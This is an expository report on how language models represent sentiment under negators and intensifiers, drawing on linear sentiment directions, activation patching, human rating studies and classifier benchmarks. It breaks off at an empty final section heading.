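# Negation and intensifiers as tests of how language models represent sentiment

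## What it means for a sentiment direction to be lexical or compositional

Sentiment is the favourable or unfavourable attitude that a piece of text expresses. Its polarity is whether that attitude is positive, as in "a wonderful film", or negative, as in "a dreadful film", and its strength is how positive or negative the attitude is. Single words carry sentiment, but the words beside them, which linguists call modifiers, can change it. A negator such as "not" can turn positive sentiment negative, an intensifier such as "very" strengthens sentiment, and a hedge such as "somewhat" weakens it.

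Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found a single direction in language models' internal activations that separates positive from negative text. They studied five families of open models (GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and StableLM). Such a direction might be compositional, recording the sentiment of the whole phrase, so that "not good" falls on the negative side. Or it might be mainly lexical, recording the polarity of single words, so that "good" counts as positive in any context and "not" contributes a small negative amount. Tests with negators and intensifiers can distinguish these possibilities, but only if they include the right words.

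### Directions in a model's activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is called the token's embedding. In a transformer, the design behind all five families above, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at one token position is called the residual stream at that position. Some of what a layer adds comes from attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions. The word "not" can affect the vector at "good" only through attention.

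A direction is a vector d of length one in the same space. The projection of an activation h onto d is their dot product, d·h, found by multiplying the matching entries of d and h and adding up the products. This number measures how far h extends along d. When d is the sentiment direction, the number is the sentiment activation at h's token and layer. The notation s(x) stands for the sentiment activation of a word or phrase x.

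Someone has to find d first. Tigges and colleagues filled a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with two positive words or two negative ones and collected the residual stream at the adjective. There are several ways to get a direction out of such a collection:

- Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without looking at the labels and takes the line from one cluster's centre to the other's.
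- Logistic regression trains a classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the weights give the direction.
- Principal component analysis takes the axis along which the activations vary most, again without labels.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that has the right effect on the model's output when its value passes from one input to another.

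Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS rotates the activations into a new set of axes, replaces the values on some of those axes with values from a second input, rotates back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match what a hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching "in a transformed basis". For sentiment, the hypothesis is that swapping the values on the selected axes between a positive and a negative review should swap the model's classifications.

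Some pairs of these methods agree much more closely than others. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, Tigges and colleagues found a similarity of 0.999 between difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.82 between k-means and DAS. In StableLM-3B, the similarity between k-means and DAS was only 0.295. Calling any one of these "the" sentiment direction of a model is therefore a little imprecise, and a finding about negation from one fitted direction may not hold for another.

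In the movie template, the word and the phrase always have the same polarity. For example, "incredible" is positive, and so is "this movie was incredible". A direction fitted to these examples could therefore be either lexical or compositional, whatever method is used to fit it and however accurately it classifies new examples of the same kind. Telling the two apart requires minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the feature under test, such as "good" and "not good".

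### Reading a direction and intervening on it

Probing means reading information out of activations, either with a trained classifier or by projecting onto a known direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

Directional patching takes two inputs with activations a and b and replaces a with a − (a·d)d + (b·d)d. The component along d then comes from the second input, and the rest of a is unchanged. Directional ablation removes the component along d, leaving a − (a·d)d, or sets it to an average value. Steering adds a multiple of d to the activations while the model generates text. The effect is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for positive next words minus its raw score for negative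 ones.

Tigges and colleagues took one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, and ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Pythia-2.8b therefore relies on the sentiment direction. But that direction could encode just a running tally of good and bad words, and ablating it would lower accuracy in the same way.

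Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem in a model they trained to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a part of the activations that behaved exactly like a variable for the entailment relation, and every exchange gave the predicted output. But that part could be broken down into two pieces that stored the identity of each word rather than the relation itself. (A network they trained on a different task, judging whether two pairs of items have the same relation, equal or unequal, did store the relations in a form that couldn't be broken down.) Likewise, a successful exchange with "not good" might change the sentiment of the phrase, or only the sum of a score for "not" and a score for "good".

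### Two accounts, one equation

A simple yardstick, adopted here to put very different experiments on one scale, is a straight line:

s(modifier + x) = c + k·s(x)

Here x is any word that the modifier can attach to. The modifier offset c is the amount that the modifier adds regardless of the word. The modifier slope k measures how the phrase's score varies with the word's score. Real activations may not lie on a line, and where they don't, k summarizes the trend.

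On the lexical account, the sentiment direction tracks the polarity of individual words, and each word contributes the same amount in any context. "Not" adds a fixed score c, and "good" contributes its usual amount, so k = 1. On the compositional account, the modifier changes what its neighbour contributes, so k differs from 1. A negator that reverses sentiment completely has k = −1, and one that only cancels it has k = 0. An intensifier has k above 1, and a hedge has k between 0 and 1.

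Both parts of the equation appear in earlier work on sentiment. In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, Cliff (1955) proposed that certain adverbs multiply the psychological value of the adjectives they modify, which is a slope with no offset. He named a later article, *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), after this idea. In *A Statistical Parsing Framework for Sentiment Classification*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2014) used both an offset and a slope in a sentiment classifier. The offset covered rules that add or subtract a fixed amount, the slope covered rules that reverse or rescale, and the program learned both from data. Because they were computing probabilities, they passed the result through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1.

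Suppose now that "good" scores +2 and "bad" scores −2. The table gives four things that "not" might do.

| What "not" does | k | c | "not good" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed score | 1 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| Cancels the word and adds a mild negative | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Partly reverses the word | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Fully reverses the word | −1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The first three rows agree exactly on "not good". This is a matter of counting unknowns: a score of −1 for "not good" says only that c + 2k = −1, and for any k there is a c that satisfies it. So an experimenter who finds "not good" on the negative side has learned nothing yet about which account is right. The word "bad" supplies the second equation, and the slope follows:

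k = [s(not good) − s(not bad)] / [s(good) − s(bad)]

This value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 for the fixed-score row and (−1 − 1)/4 = −0.5 for the partial-reversal row. The lexical account is identifiable by its absurd-sounding prediction that "not bad" scores well below "bad".

Intensifiers work the same way. Suppose "good" scores +2 and "bad" scores −2. If "very" adds a fixed +1, "very good" scores +3 and "very bad" scores −1, which is milder than plain "bad". If "very" multiplies by 1.5, the scores are +3 and −3, so only the score for "very bad" differs between the two cases. For a hedge such as "somewhat", adding a fixed −1 gives +1 for "somewhat good" and −3 for "somewhat bad", while halving gives +1 and −1.

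Two words are still not quite enough for negation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, set out two rules that automatic systems commonly apply to "not". The reversing rule replaces s(x) with −s(x). The shifting rule moves the score a fixed distance b towards the opposite polarity:

s(not x) = s(x) − sign(s(x))·b

They found that human ratings fit neither rule. The shifting rule resembles the lexical account, which gives "not" a fixed score, but it lowers the scores of positive words and raises those of negative words. The contribution of "not" therefore depends on the word next to it, which makes the rule compositional. With b = 3, the rule gives −1 for "not good" and +1 for "not bad", the same values as the partial reversal in the table.

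Stronger words separate the shifting rule from partial reversal. If "great" scores +4, the shifting rule puts "not great" at +1, above "not good", while partial reversal puts it at −2, below "not good". Dong and colleagues thought the second ordering unreasonable and took it as an objection to plain reversal, which also makes "not very good" worse than "not good". Among positive words alone, the shifting rule has a slope of exactly 1, so an experiment that tested only those words could not distinguish it from the lexical account. A proper test therefore needs words of both polarities and of more than one strength.

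Sentiment also has to be measured on a single scale from negative through neutral to positive. Alongside the sentiment direction, y, Tigges and colleagues found a second direction, v, for "valenced words", which are words with sentiment of either polarity. The sum v + y points towards positive sentiment, and v − y points towards negative sentiment. If v and y were perpendicular and "very" added one fixed vector along v, scores for positivity and negativity would both go up. "Very good" and "very bad" would each look stronger on its own scale, even though "very" had contributed the same vector to both and left their scores along y unchanged.

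### Why a fixed "not" cannot reverse both words

The lexical account has a geometric form. Suppose that the activation for "not x" is the activation for x plus one fixed vector n, the same for every x, and that the score is a linear readout, s = d·h + b, with b a constant. Then

s(not x) = d·(h(x) + n) + b = s(x) + d·n

and every word shifts by the same amount, d·n. To make "good" negative, d·n has to be below −s(good), which is a negative number. To make "bad" positive, d·n has to be above −s(bad), which is a positive number. No number is both, so no choice of n reverses the two words together. The gap between them doesn't change either: "not good" ends up exactly as far above "not bad" as "good" was above "bad".

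Passing the score through an increasing curve, such as the logistic function of Dong and colleagues, can stretch or shrink the gap between "not good" and "not bad", but "not good" still scores higher. A measured slope somewhat different from 1 might therefore come from the curve. Reversing the order requires either an interaction, meaning a step in the computation where the effect of "not" depends on the word it modifies, or a readout that rises in some places and falls in others.

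Averaging can also mislead. If a researcher scores a phrase by the mean sentiment activation of its tokens, "somewhat good" scores half of s(somewhat) plus half of s(good). This gives k = 0.5, as expected for a hedge, even if the two words do not interact. Comparing the phrase with one of the same length, in which a neutral word replaces the modifier, corrects for this.

A model could handle negation correctly even if its sentiment direction d is purely lexical. It could keep a word-level score along d, represent the presence of "not" elsewhere in the residual stream, and combine the two in a later layer. It would then answer questions about "not good" correctly, even though negation never reversed the score along d.

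### Where zero lies

A raw projection of zero does not mark neutral sentiment, so a token with positive sentiment can have a negative activation. Tigges and colleagues plotted the sentiment activations of web-text tokens in the first layer of Pythia-2.8b on an axis that runs from about −0.5 to −0.2. Tokens with positive sentiment dominate the right-hand end, where activations are still negative. For GPT-2 small, the corresponding axis runs from about −4 to beyond +2. The zero point probably shifts because all activations in a layer share a large component that is unrelated to sentiment but has a nonzero projection onto d.

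So someone has to choose a zero, for instance the average over a body of text. In an earlier version of the work, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, measured the size of a sign change around the mean activation. Moving the zero to a new point z turns every score s into s′ = s − z, and the equation becomes

s′(modifier + x) = [c + (k − 1)z] + k·s′(x)

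Moving the zero leaves the activations and the slope k unchanged, but it changes the offset unless k is 1, and it can change the signs of individual phrases. In the partial reversal, k is −0.5, "not good" is at −1 and "not bad" is at +1. If the zero moves to +1.5, "good" scores +0.5 and "not good" −2.5, so negation flips the sign. But "bad" scores −3.5 and "not bad" −0.5, so the sign stays negative.

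A sign flip for "good" alone may result entirely from where zero is placed. Flips in both directions are much better evidence. If "good" lies above some point and "not good" below it, while "bad" lies below that point and "not bad" above it, then negation has reversed the order of the two words, and k is negative wherever the point is. This holds only if plain and modified words share the same zero. When a researcher compares an early layer with a late one, the part that the activations have in common may have grown or changed direction between the two, so each layer needs its own zero.

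### Layers and positions

A sentiment direction can be lexical at one place in a model and compositional at another. At the embedding layer it is lexical by construction, because the embedding table has only one vector for "good", whether or not "not" comes before it. GPT-2 also adds a position vector, but that vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Sentiment is already visible at this layer. When Tigges and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives from GPT-2 small, the two groups separated, and verbs such as "loved" and "despised" fell on the appropriate sides. Both the lexical and compositional accounts therefore predict good separation of single words in the first layers.

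A token's representation can reflect context only after attention has run. Tigges and colleagues fitted k-means to adjectives in GPT-2 small and tested the resulting direction on adverbs in an unrelated sentence about a traveller. Accuracy was 50% at the embedding layer, rose unevenly to 84% at layer 6 and fell to 32% at the last layer. In several models, directional patching also transferred best to real film reviews at layers near the middle. They speculated that models form more abstract concepts there. The middle layers are a sensible place to look for composition, but a direction that transfers from adjectives to adverbs could still represent only the sentiment of single words.

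The position of a negation matters because GPT-2, Pythia and the other models in this group read from left to right, so the activation at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "not good", the vector at "good" can reflect the "not". In "Good? Not at all", the "not" comes too late to affect the vector at "Good", which is identical in every layer to the one in a text that starts the same way but continues with praise. Any effect of the "not" can appear only at tokens after "Good". BERT, an older kind of model, reads the whole sentence at once and doesn't have this restriction.

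Later tokens carry sentiment too. In the film reviews described above, ablating the sentiment direction at the commas alone cut accuracy from 100% to 82%, almost half the drop from ablating it everywhere, even though a comma has no polarity of its own. A measurement only at the adjective could therefore give a slope of 1 while the sentiment of the whole phrase is represented a token or two later.

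## How people rate negated and intensified phrases

The lexical and compositional accounts disagree about the modifier slope k, but testing them also requires a target value for k. Human judgements suggest that full reversal (k = −1) is the wrong target for "not". People usually rate "not good" as less negative than "bad" and "not bad" as less positive than "good", and the gap is larger for "not bad".

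### Scoring phrases by comparison

People find it hard to rate a long list of words consistently on a numerical scale, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked crowdworkers to compare terms instead. The terms were 1,621 everyday positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases that combine those words with 64 modifiers. The modifiers were negators ("no", "never", "will not be"), modal verbs ("might", "should") and degree adverbs, which include both intensifiers and hedges. Crowdworkers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Ten people answered each of the 6,414 questions.

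A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so scores run from −1 to 1. "Severe" scores −0.833, "increasingly difficult" −0.583, "did not harm" 0.194 and "favor" 0.653. When the researchers split the answers to each question into two halves and scored the terms separately from each, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. They estimated that the smallest difference in score people reliably notice is 0.069.

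A term scores zero on this scale when people picked it as most positive as often as most negative. This depends on the other terms in the list, so zero is not a measured neutral point. As with the sentiment activation, the choice of zero affects the offset c but not the slope.

### What negation does to the scores

Negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Scores fell noticeably for 264 of the 265 positive words and rose for all 71 negative words. If negators had a fixed score, as in the lexical account, they would have moved both groups in the same direction, so that account does not describe human judgement.

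"Not" by itself lowered 45 positive words by 0.959 and raised 14 negative words by 0.735. These averages allow a rough estimate of the slope. If the typical positive word scores +a and the typical negative word −a, then

k = 1 − (0.959 + 0.735)/2a = 1 − 0.847/a

If a is 0.6, close to the scores of "good" and "easy", the slope k is about −0.4 and c is about −0.1. If a is 0.5, k is about −0.7. The slope would reach zero only if a were 0.85, which would make the typical word stronger than "severe". So k is very likely negative, but its size depends on the words.

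The larger change for positive words may not mean that "not" affects positive and negative words differently. With any slope below 1, the ratings of strong words change more than those of weak ones, so the positive words would also have changed more if those in the sample happened to be stronger than the negative ones.

Individual phrases also vary widely around the averages. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar scores, but "never" affects each differently. It lowers "easy" from 0.598 to just below zero (−0.112), almost exactly reverses "good" (from 0.556 to −0.542), and makes "better" more positive (from 0.486 to 0.666). No line or smooth curve that takes only the word's score as input could plausibly produce all three results.

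"Never better" is a special case because it means that nothing was better, which is high praise. Including it makes "never" look like the weakest negator in the data, with a mean change of −0.650 over seven positive words. The mean for the other six words is about −0.79, close to "may not" (−0.758) and "nothing" (−0.755). The strongest negator was "will not be", at −1.066.

Modal verbs had a milder effect in the same directions. They lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.317 and raised those of negative words by 0.238, so "might" and "could" behave rather like hedges.

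### Intensifiers and hedges

Degree adverbs changed the scores much less than negators did. The average absolute change was 0.201 for positive words and 0.166 for negative words, roughly a fifth of the effect of negation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that 35% of the changes for positive words and 37% for negative words were too small to notice, although their counts of rises and falls imply 27% and 33%.

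The adverbs also had inconsistent effects. "Certainly" raised the rating of "important" by about 0.21 but lowered that of "hope" by about 0.31. "Highly" was the only intensifier that consistently raised the ratings of positive words by a significant amount, while "extremely" and "very very" made negative words clearly more negative. The hedges "fairly", "relatively" and "probably" weakened positive words, as expected. "Less" lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.835, almost as much as a negator, even though grammar books class it as a degree adverb.

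The small effect of intensifiers may come partly from the method. Scores cannot exceed 1, so an intensifier can add little to the score of a strong word that already wins most of its comparisons, but this cap doesn't limit how far a hedge can lower it.

Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, described a program that needs an explicit number for every modifier. The program, SO-CAL, looks up words in dictionaries that rate them from −5 to +5, applies the modifiers and combines the results into a score for a whole review. Each intensifier or hedge changes the word's score by a percentage, which makes it a pure slope with no offset:

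| Modifier | Change | Slope k |
|---|---|---|
| slightly | −50% | 0.5 |
| somewhat | −30% | 0.7 |
| pretty | −10% | 0.9 |
| really | +15% | 1.15 |
| very | +25% | 1.25 |
| extraordinarily | +50% | 1.5 |
| most | +100% | 2 |

"Sleazy", for example, has a score of −3, and "somewhat" weakens it by 30%, so "somewhat sleazy" gets −2.1. Taboada and colleagues preferred multiplying to adding a fixed amount because "truly" should strengthen "fantastic" more than "okay". The percentages are settings in a program rather than ratings, so they are weak evidence about people, but they are similar in size to the effects in the ratings. For a word rated 0.6, an intensifier that adds 0.2 multiplies the rating by 1.33, and a hedge that subtracts 0.2 multiplies it by 0.67.

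### Reversal and shift

SO-CAL's dictionary scores "excellent" at +5, so plain reversal would score "not excellent" at −5, the same as "atrocious". Like Dong and colleagues, Taboada and colleagues argued that a negated strong word should not sound worse than a negated milder one. Their program, SO-CAL, instead uses the shifting rule with a distance of 4. The table compares the two rules on words from their examples.

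| Word | Score | "Not" reverses | "Not" shifts by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrific | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| great | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| acceptable | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| bad | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| dreadful | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |

The shift rule captures the lukewarm tone of "She's not terrific but not terrible either" by scoring "not terrific" at +1 and "not terrible" at −1. It also gives "not acceptable" the harshest score, which sounds right, since something that is not acceptable must be quite bad.

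No single slope and offset can express this rule, because c is −4 for positive words and +4 for negative ones. Measuring the slope from one positive and one negative word of equal strength a gives 1 − 4/a. The slope is −1/3 for "good" and "bad", zero for "great" and "dreadful", and +0.2 for "terrific" and "terrible". Two experimenters studying the same system could therefore disagree about whether negation reverses sentiment because they chose different adjectives.

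The human ratings fall between the shift and reversal rules. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that negation tended to change the scores of the strongest words most, whereas the shift rule changes all scores by the same amount. But the changes were substantially smaller than reversal requires. A word's score changes by c + (k − 1)s(x), so a change that grows with the word's strength implies a slope k below 1 among words of the same polarity. Partial reversal is the best simple summary, but it leaves out a lot, as the three "never" phrases show.

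### Why "not good" and "not bad" are not mirror images

Part of the explanation is logical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes contradictories, exactly one of which must be true, from contraries, which can't both be true but may both be false. "The film is good" is the contradictory of "the film is not good" but only a contrary of "the film is bad", because a film can be neither good nor bad. "Not good" therefore covers everything from middling to dreadful, and "not bad" everything from middling to superb.

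Listeners often take "not good" to mean "rather bad", an inference that linguists call negative strengthening. They are less likely to take "not bad" to mean "rather good", although the two phrases have the same logical form. Gotzner and Mazzarella tested this in *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* (2021) with 20 pairs of opposites in short dialogues, such as an employee telling a boss "Your schedule is not fair". Two groups of 60 people judged what the speaker meant on a seven-point scale from the adjective to its opposite. Both groups interpreted negated positive adjectives as closer to their opposites than negated negative ones. Gotzner and Mazzarella cite two earlier studies that did not find this difference.

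The traditional explanation is politeness. Calling someone's work "bad" is hurtful, so a polite speaker says "not good", and a listener who knows this infers the harsher meaning. Nobody needs to soften "good", so a speaker who says "not bad" presumably had a reason to avoid saying "good", and the listener infers a middling meaning.

Gotzner and Mazzarella found only partial support for this. If politeness were the cause, the inference from "not fair" to "unfair" should strengthen when a subordinate speaks to a superior, while the inference from "not unfair" to "fair" should stay the same. Listeners did strengthen subordinates' remarks more, but for both kinds of adjective. Varying whether the speakers were friends or had just met did not produce the predicted pattern either, except in exploratory analyses that took gender into account.

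Gotzner and Scontras (2026), in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, proposed that speakers use "not good" so that they can deny having meant "bad" if challenged. They ran three experiments with 60 participants each and told participants about the speaker's habits in advance. The asymmetry was statistically significant for a speaker who habitually denied implied meanings but not for one who stood by them. It was also significant for a speaker concerned with their own image but not for one who protected other people's feelings, the opposite of what the politeness account predicts.

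The evidence for loopholes over politeness is weak. In the joint analysis of all three experiments, the estimated asymmetry was 0.31 for the loophole speaker and 0.24 for the polite one, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so the cause remains unsettled. For testing a model, the direction of the asymmetry matters more than its cause. Negation usually moves positive words further towards the opposite pole than it moves negative words, which gives "not" a slightly negative offset.

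The amount of strengthening also depends on the adjective. Salman and Almor (2025), in *Scalar diversity, negative strengthening, and adjectival semantics*, reanalysed ratings of 37 adjective pairs. Features of the scale, such as whether it has an endpoint and whether the adjective is extreme, explained most of the variation in strengthening. The words' positivity and emotional arousal explained almost none of the rest. A word's sentiment score is therefore not enough to predict how "not" will change its meaning.

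### What the negator applies to

A negator's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "not very good", "not" applies to "very good", so the phrase literally denies only a high degree of goodness and is also true of something that is merely good.

Simply reversing the sign of SO-CAL's scores, however, makes "not very good" (−3.75) more negative than "not good" (−3). Taboada and colleagues considered letting "not" reverse the intensifier too, so that "very" weakens "good", which gives "not very good" a score of −2.25. Their shift rule gives it −0.25, compared with −1 for "not good". Both methods make "not very good" the milder criticism.

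Human ratings don't clearly show that "very" softens a negation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that "not very" lowered the ratings of 14 positive words by 0.961 on average, almost the same as the 0.959 for "not", although the comparison is loose because the two averages come from different sets of words. A plausible reason is that people strengthen "not very" when they interpret it. "Not very clean" may literally allow for "fairly clean", but listeners tend to take it to mean "dirty". According to Salman and Almor, Gotzner and Mazzarella reported in 2024 that this strengthening is greater with positive adjectives such as "clean" than with negative ones such as "dirty".

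A negator's scope can also include words that don't directly follow it. In "Nobody gives a good performance in this movie", the negator comes three words before "good". In "I don't think this will be a problem", the negator is attached to "think" but in effect denies that this will be a problem. Word order can also change the scope. "With no job will I be happy" means that every job would make the speaker unhappy, while "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker would be happy without a job. The two sentences contain the same words, so adding up a fixed score for each word gives them the same total.

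### Mouse movements and brain recordings

Ratings record people's final interpretation of a phrase, but not how they reached it. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked how interpretations develop over time. In their first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really really good" and "really not good" one word at a time and moved a mouse cursor to show the meaning on a scale between two opposites. The experiment used six pairs of opposites, including good and bad, happy and sad, and fast and slow.

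With affirmative phrases, the cursor moved towards the adjective's side from about 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. With negated phrases, it first moved the same way, between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and turned towards the opposite side only from 700 milliseconds. It stopped short of where it did for the opposite adjective, so "not good", for example, ended on the bad side but closer to the middle than "bad". The final positions also varied more for negated phrases. Participants received feedback after each trial, which might have taught them where to stop, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 55 new people and no feedback on their interpretations. The pattern was the same, with the turn at 910 milliseconds. In both experiments, the final interpretations imply a slope between −1 and 0.

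The brain recordings look different from the ratings. Twenty-six people read similar phrases during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Zuanazzi and colleagues trained a classifier on affirmative phrases to tell adjectives at the low end of a scale, such as "bad", from those at the high end, such as "good". When they applied it to negated phrases, it still classified the adjectives correctly more often than chance in several periods between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. It would have been wrong more often than chance if the brain represented "not bad" as it represents "good".

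A classifier trained on both kinds of phrase was less accurate on the negated ones from 130 to 190 milliseconds. Zuanazzi and colleagues concluded that negation weakens the representation of an adjective rather than inverting it. In this report's terms, that resembles a slope between 0 and 1. However, classification accuracy measures how well two groups separate, not the distance between them, so lower accuracy could also mean noisier signals.

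The MEG experiment has other limits as a guide to sentiment. Only one of its four adjective pairs was good and bad, and the others described temperature, loudness and brightness. Participants answered only after a test number appeared, 1.85 seconds after the adjective, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have masked later effects of negation. All four pairs were contraries, which allow values in between, so pairs that don't, such as "dead" and "alive", might behave differently.

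The mouse and MEG results are compatible because the mouse results concern the meaning people settle on, while the MEG results concern the brain's response to the adjective in the first half second. This difference matters when choosing which result a model should match. If a model's sentiment activation at "good" shrinks after "not" but stays positive, the model would resemble the MEG result but not match what people take "not good" to mean.

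### The target for a model

A direction that represents sentiment as people judge it should order these phrases from negative to positive: "bad", "not good", "not bad", "good". A lexical direction gets this order wrong because it places "not bad" below "bad". A direction that fully reverses sentiment under negation makes "not good" equal to "bad" and "not bad" equal to "good". The best-worst scale compresses its ends and a sentiment activation need not, so the order and the sign of the slope are fairer tests than any exact value.

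| Modifier | Slope k | Offset c |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | between −1 and 0, perhaps −0.4 for words of medium strength | slightly negative |
| "very", "extremely" | a little above 1 | near 0 |
| "somewhat", "fairly" | a little below 1 | near 0 |

An intensifier should have an effect several times smaller than that of "not", so an experiment large enough to detect the effect of negation might still miss that of "very". Extreme adjectives such as "terrific" may give a different slope from "good", and "less" belongs with the negators when it modifies a positive word.

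Some phrases should break the pattern. "Never better" should score above "better", and "not very good" isn't necessarily milder than "not good". A model that used a single line to set the value of every negated phrase would be compositional in the sense used here, but it would get "never better" wrong.

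## How sentiment classifiers handle negation and intensifiers

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels text as positive or negative, sometimes on a finer scale. Its output is a sentiment score, so researchers can compare its scores for "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" without first finding a sentiment direction inside the model. Some classifiers clearly do more than add up word scores. But a classifier can be over 90% accurate on ordinary reviews and still fail on sentences as simple as "The food is not poor".

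### Negated positive and negated negative sentences

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film reviews that researchers still use. They split 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases based on grammatical structure, and three people rated each phrase from very negative to very positive. Because every phrase has its own label, a classifier can learn how adding a modifier changes a phrase's label.

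Socher and colleagues used the Treebank to compare three recursive networks, which compute a vector for each phrase from the vectors of its two parts. The plain network takes weighted sums of the entries of the two vectors and passes them through tanh, an S-shaped function. The matrix-vector network also gives every word a matrix that multiplies its neighbour's vector. The tensor network adds weighted products of pairs of entries to the plain network's sums. If u is the two vectors stacked together, the phrase's vector is tanh(uᵀVu + Wu), where V and W hold learned weights. The products let the effect of "not" depend directly on the word beside it, which is needed to reverse both "good" and "bad". For comparison, they included a bigram classifier, which adds up scores for single words and pairs of adjacent words.

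One test measured how often a model's label changed from positive to negative when 21 positive sentences were negated. The test for negative sentences was less strict, because a film that is "not terrible" need not be good. A model passed if negation raised its activation for the non-negative classes by any amount.

| Model | Negated positive: label reversed | Negated negative: activation raised | All test sentences, positive or negative |
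|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram classifier | 19.0% | 27.3% | 83.1% |
| Plain recursive network | 33.3% | 45.5% | 82.4% |
| Matrix-vector network | 52.4% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Tensor network | 71.4% | 81.8% | 85.4% |

The bigram classifier raised the activation for only about a quarter of the negated negatives, roughly as the lexical account predicts. The tensor network's 71.4% is only 15 sentences out of 21, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the gap between 4 sentences and 15 is hard to attribute to chance.

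The sizes of the changes are more informative. Negation lowered the tensor network's average activation by 0.57 for positive sentences and raised it by 0.35 for negative ones. In the other three models, negation lowered the average by 0.16 to 0.5 for positive sentences but changed it by no more than 0.01 for negative ones. A fixed negative score for "not" could produce those three models' results, because a negative sentence has little positive activation left to lose, but it could not produce the tensor network's rise of 0.35. If both of the tensor network's averages are on the same scale from 0 to 1, plain positive and negative sentences differ by at most 1, and negation reduced that difference by 0.92. The tensor network's slope k is then at most 0.08, and below zero if the original difference was smaller than 0.92.

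### Simple sentences as a test

By 2020, classifiers had become far more accurate on film reviews, but many still failed on easy negations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester writes a template, fills its slots from word lists to produce many simple sentences such as "I didn't love the food", and checks the classifier's output against the known answers.

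They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They had fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa (trained them further) on SST-2, the version of the Treebank with only positive and negative labels. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got wrong.

| Sentences | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
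| Plain, with sentiment: "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Plain, neutral: "That is a private aircraft" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private" | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
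| Negated positive with an interruption: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues accepted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct for negated negatives. A classifier that gave "not" a fixed negative score would still fail nearly all of these tests. Four of the five systems passed most of them, so they must have learned something about "not" beside a negative word, but what they learned was often narrow. BERT's failure rate rose from 13.2% to 84.8% when the negation came at the end of the sentence, even though BERT can use later words when processing earlier ones.

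The neutral sentences roughly show the modifier offset c, because only the offset remains when a word scores zero. Amazon's system failed on 4.8% of plain neutral sentences and 74.2% of negated ones, so "not" often changed the label even when there was no sentiment to reverse. (BERT and RoBERTa fail with or without "not" because their training data had no neutral label.) People's ratings suggest only a slightly negative offset.

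Google's system also failed on 76.4% of simple negated positives such as "I didn't love the food". It would have got those right if it had given "not" a strongly negative score. Together with the 54.2% failure rate on negated negatives, this suggests that negation often has too little effect of any kind on the system's output, although the two tests used different templates.

There is less evidence on intensifiers than on negation. In a question-answering test, a larger version of BERT was given a text in which one person was worried about a project and another was "extremely worried", and had to identify who was least worried. It failed 91.3% of the time, but the word "least" may have caused the errors rather than "extremely".

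### Large language models as classifiers

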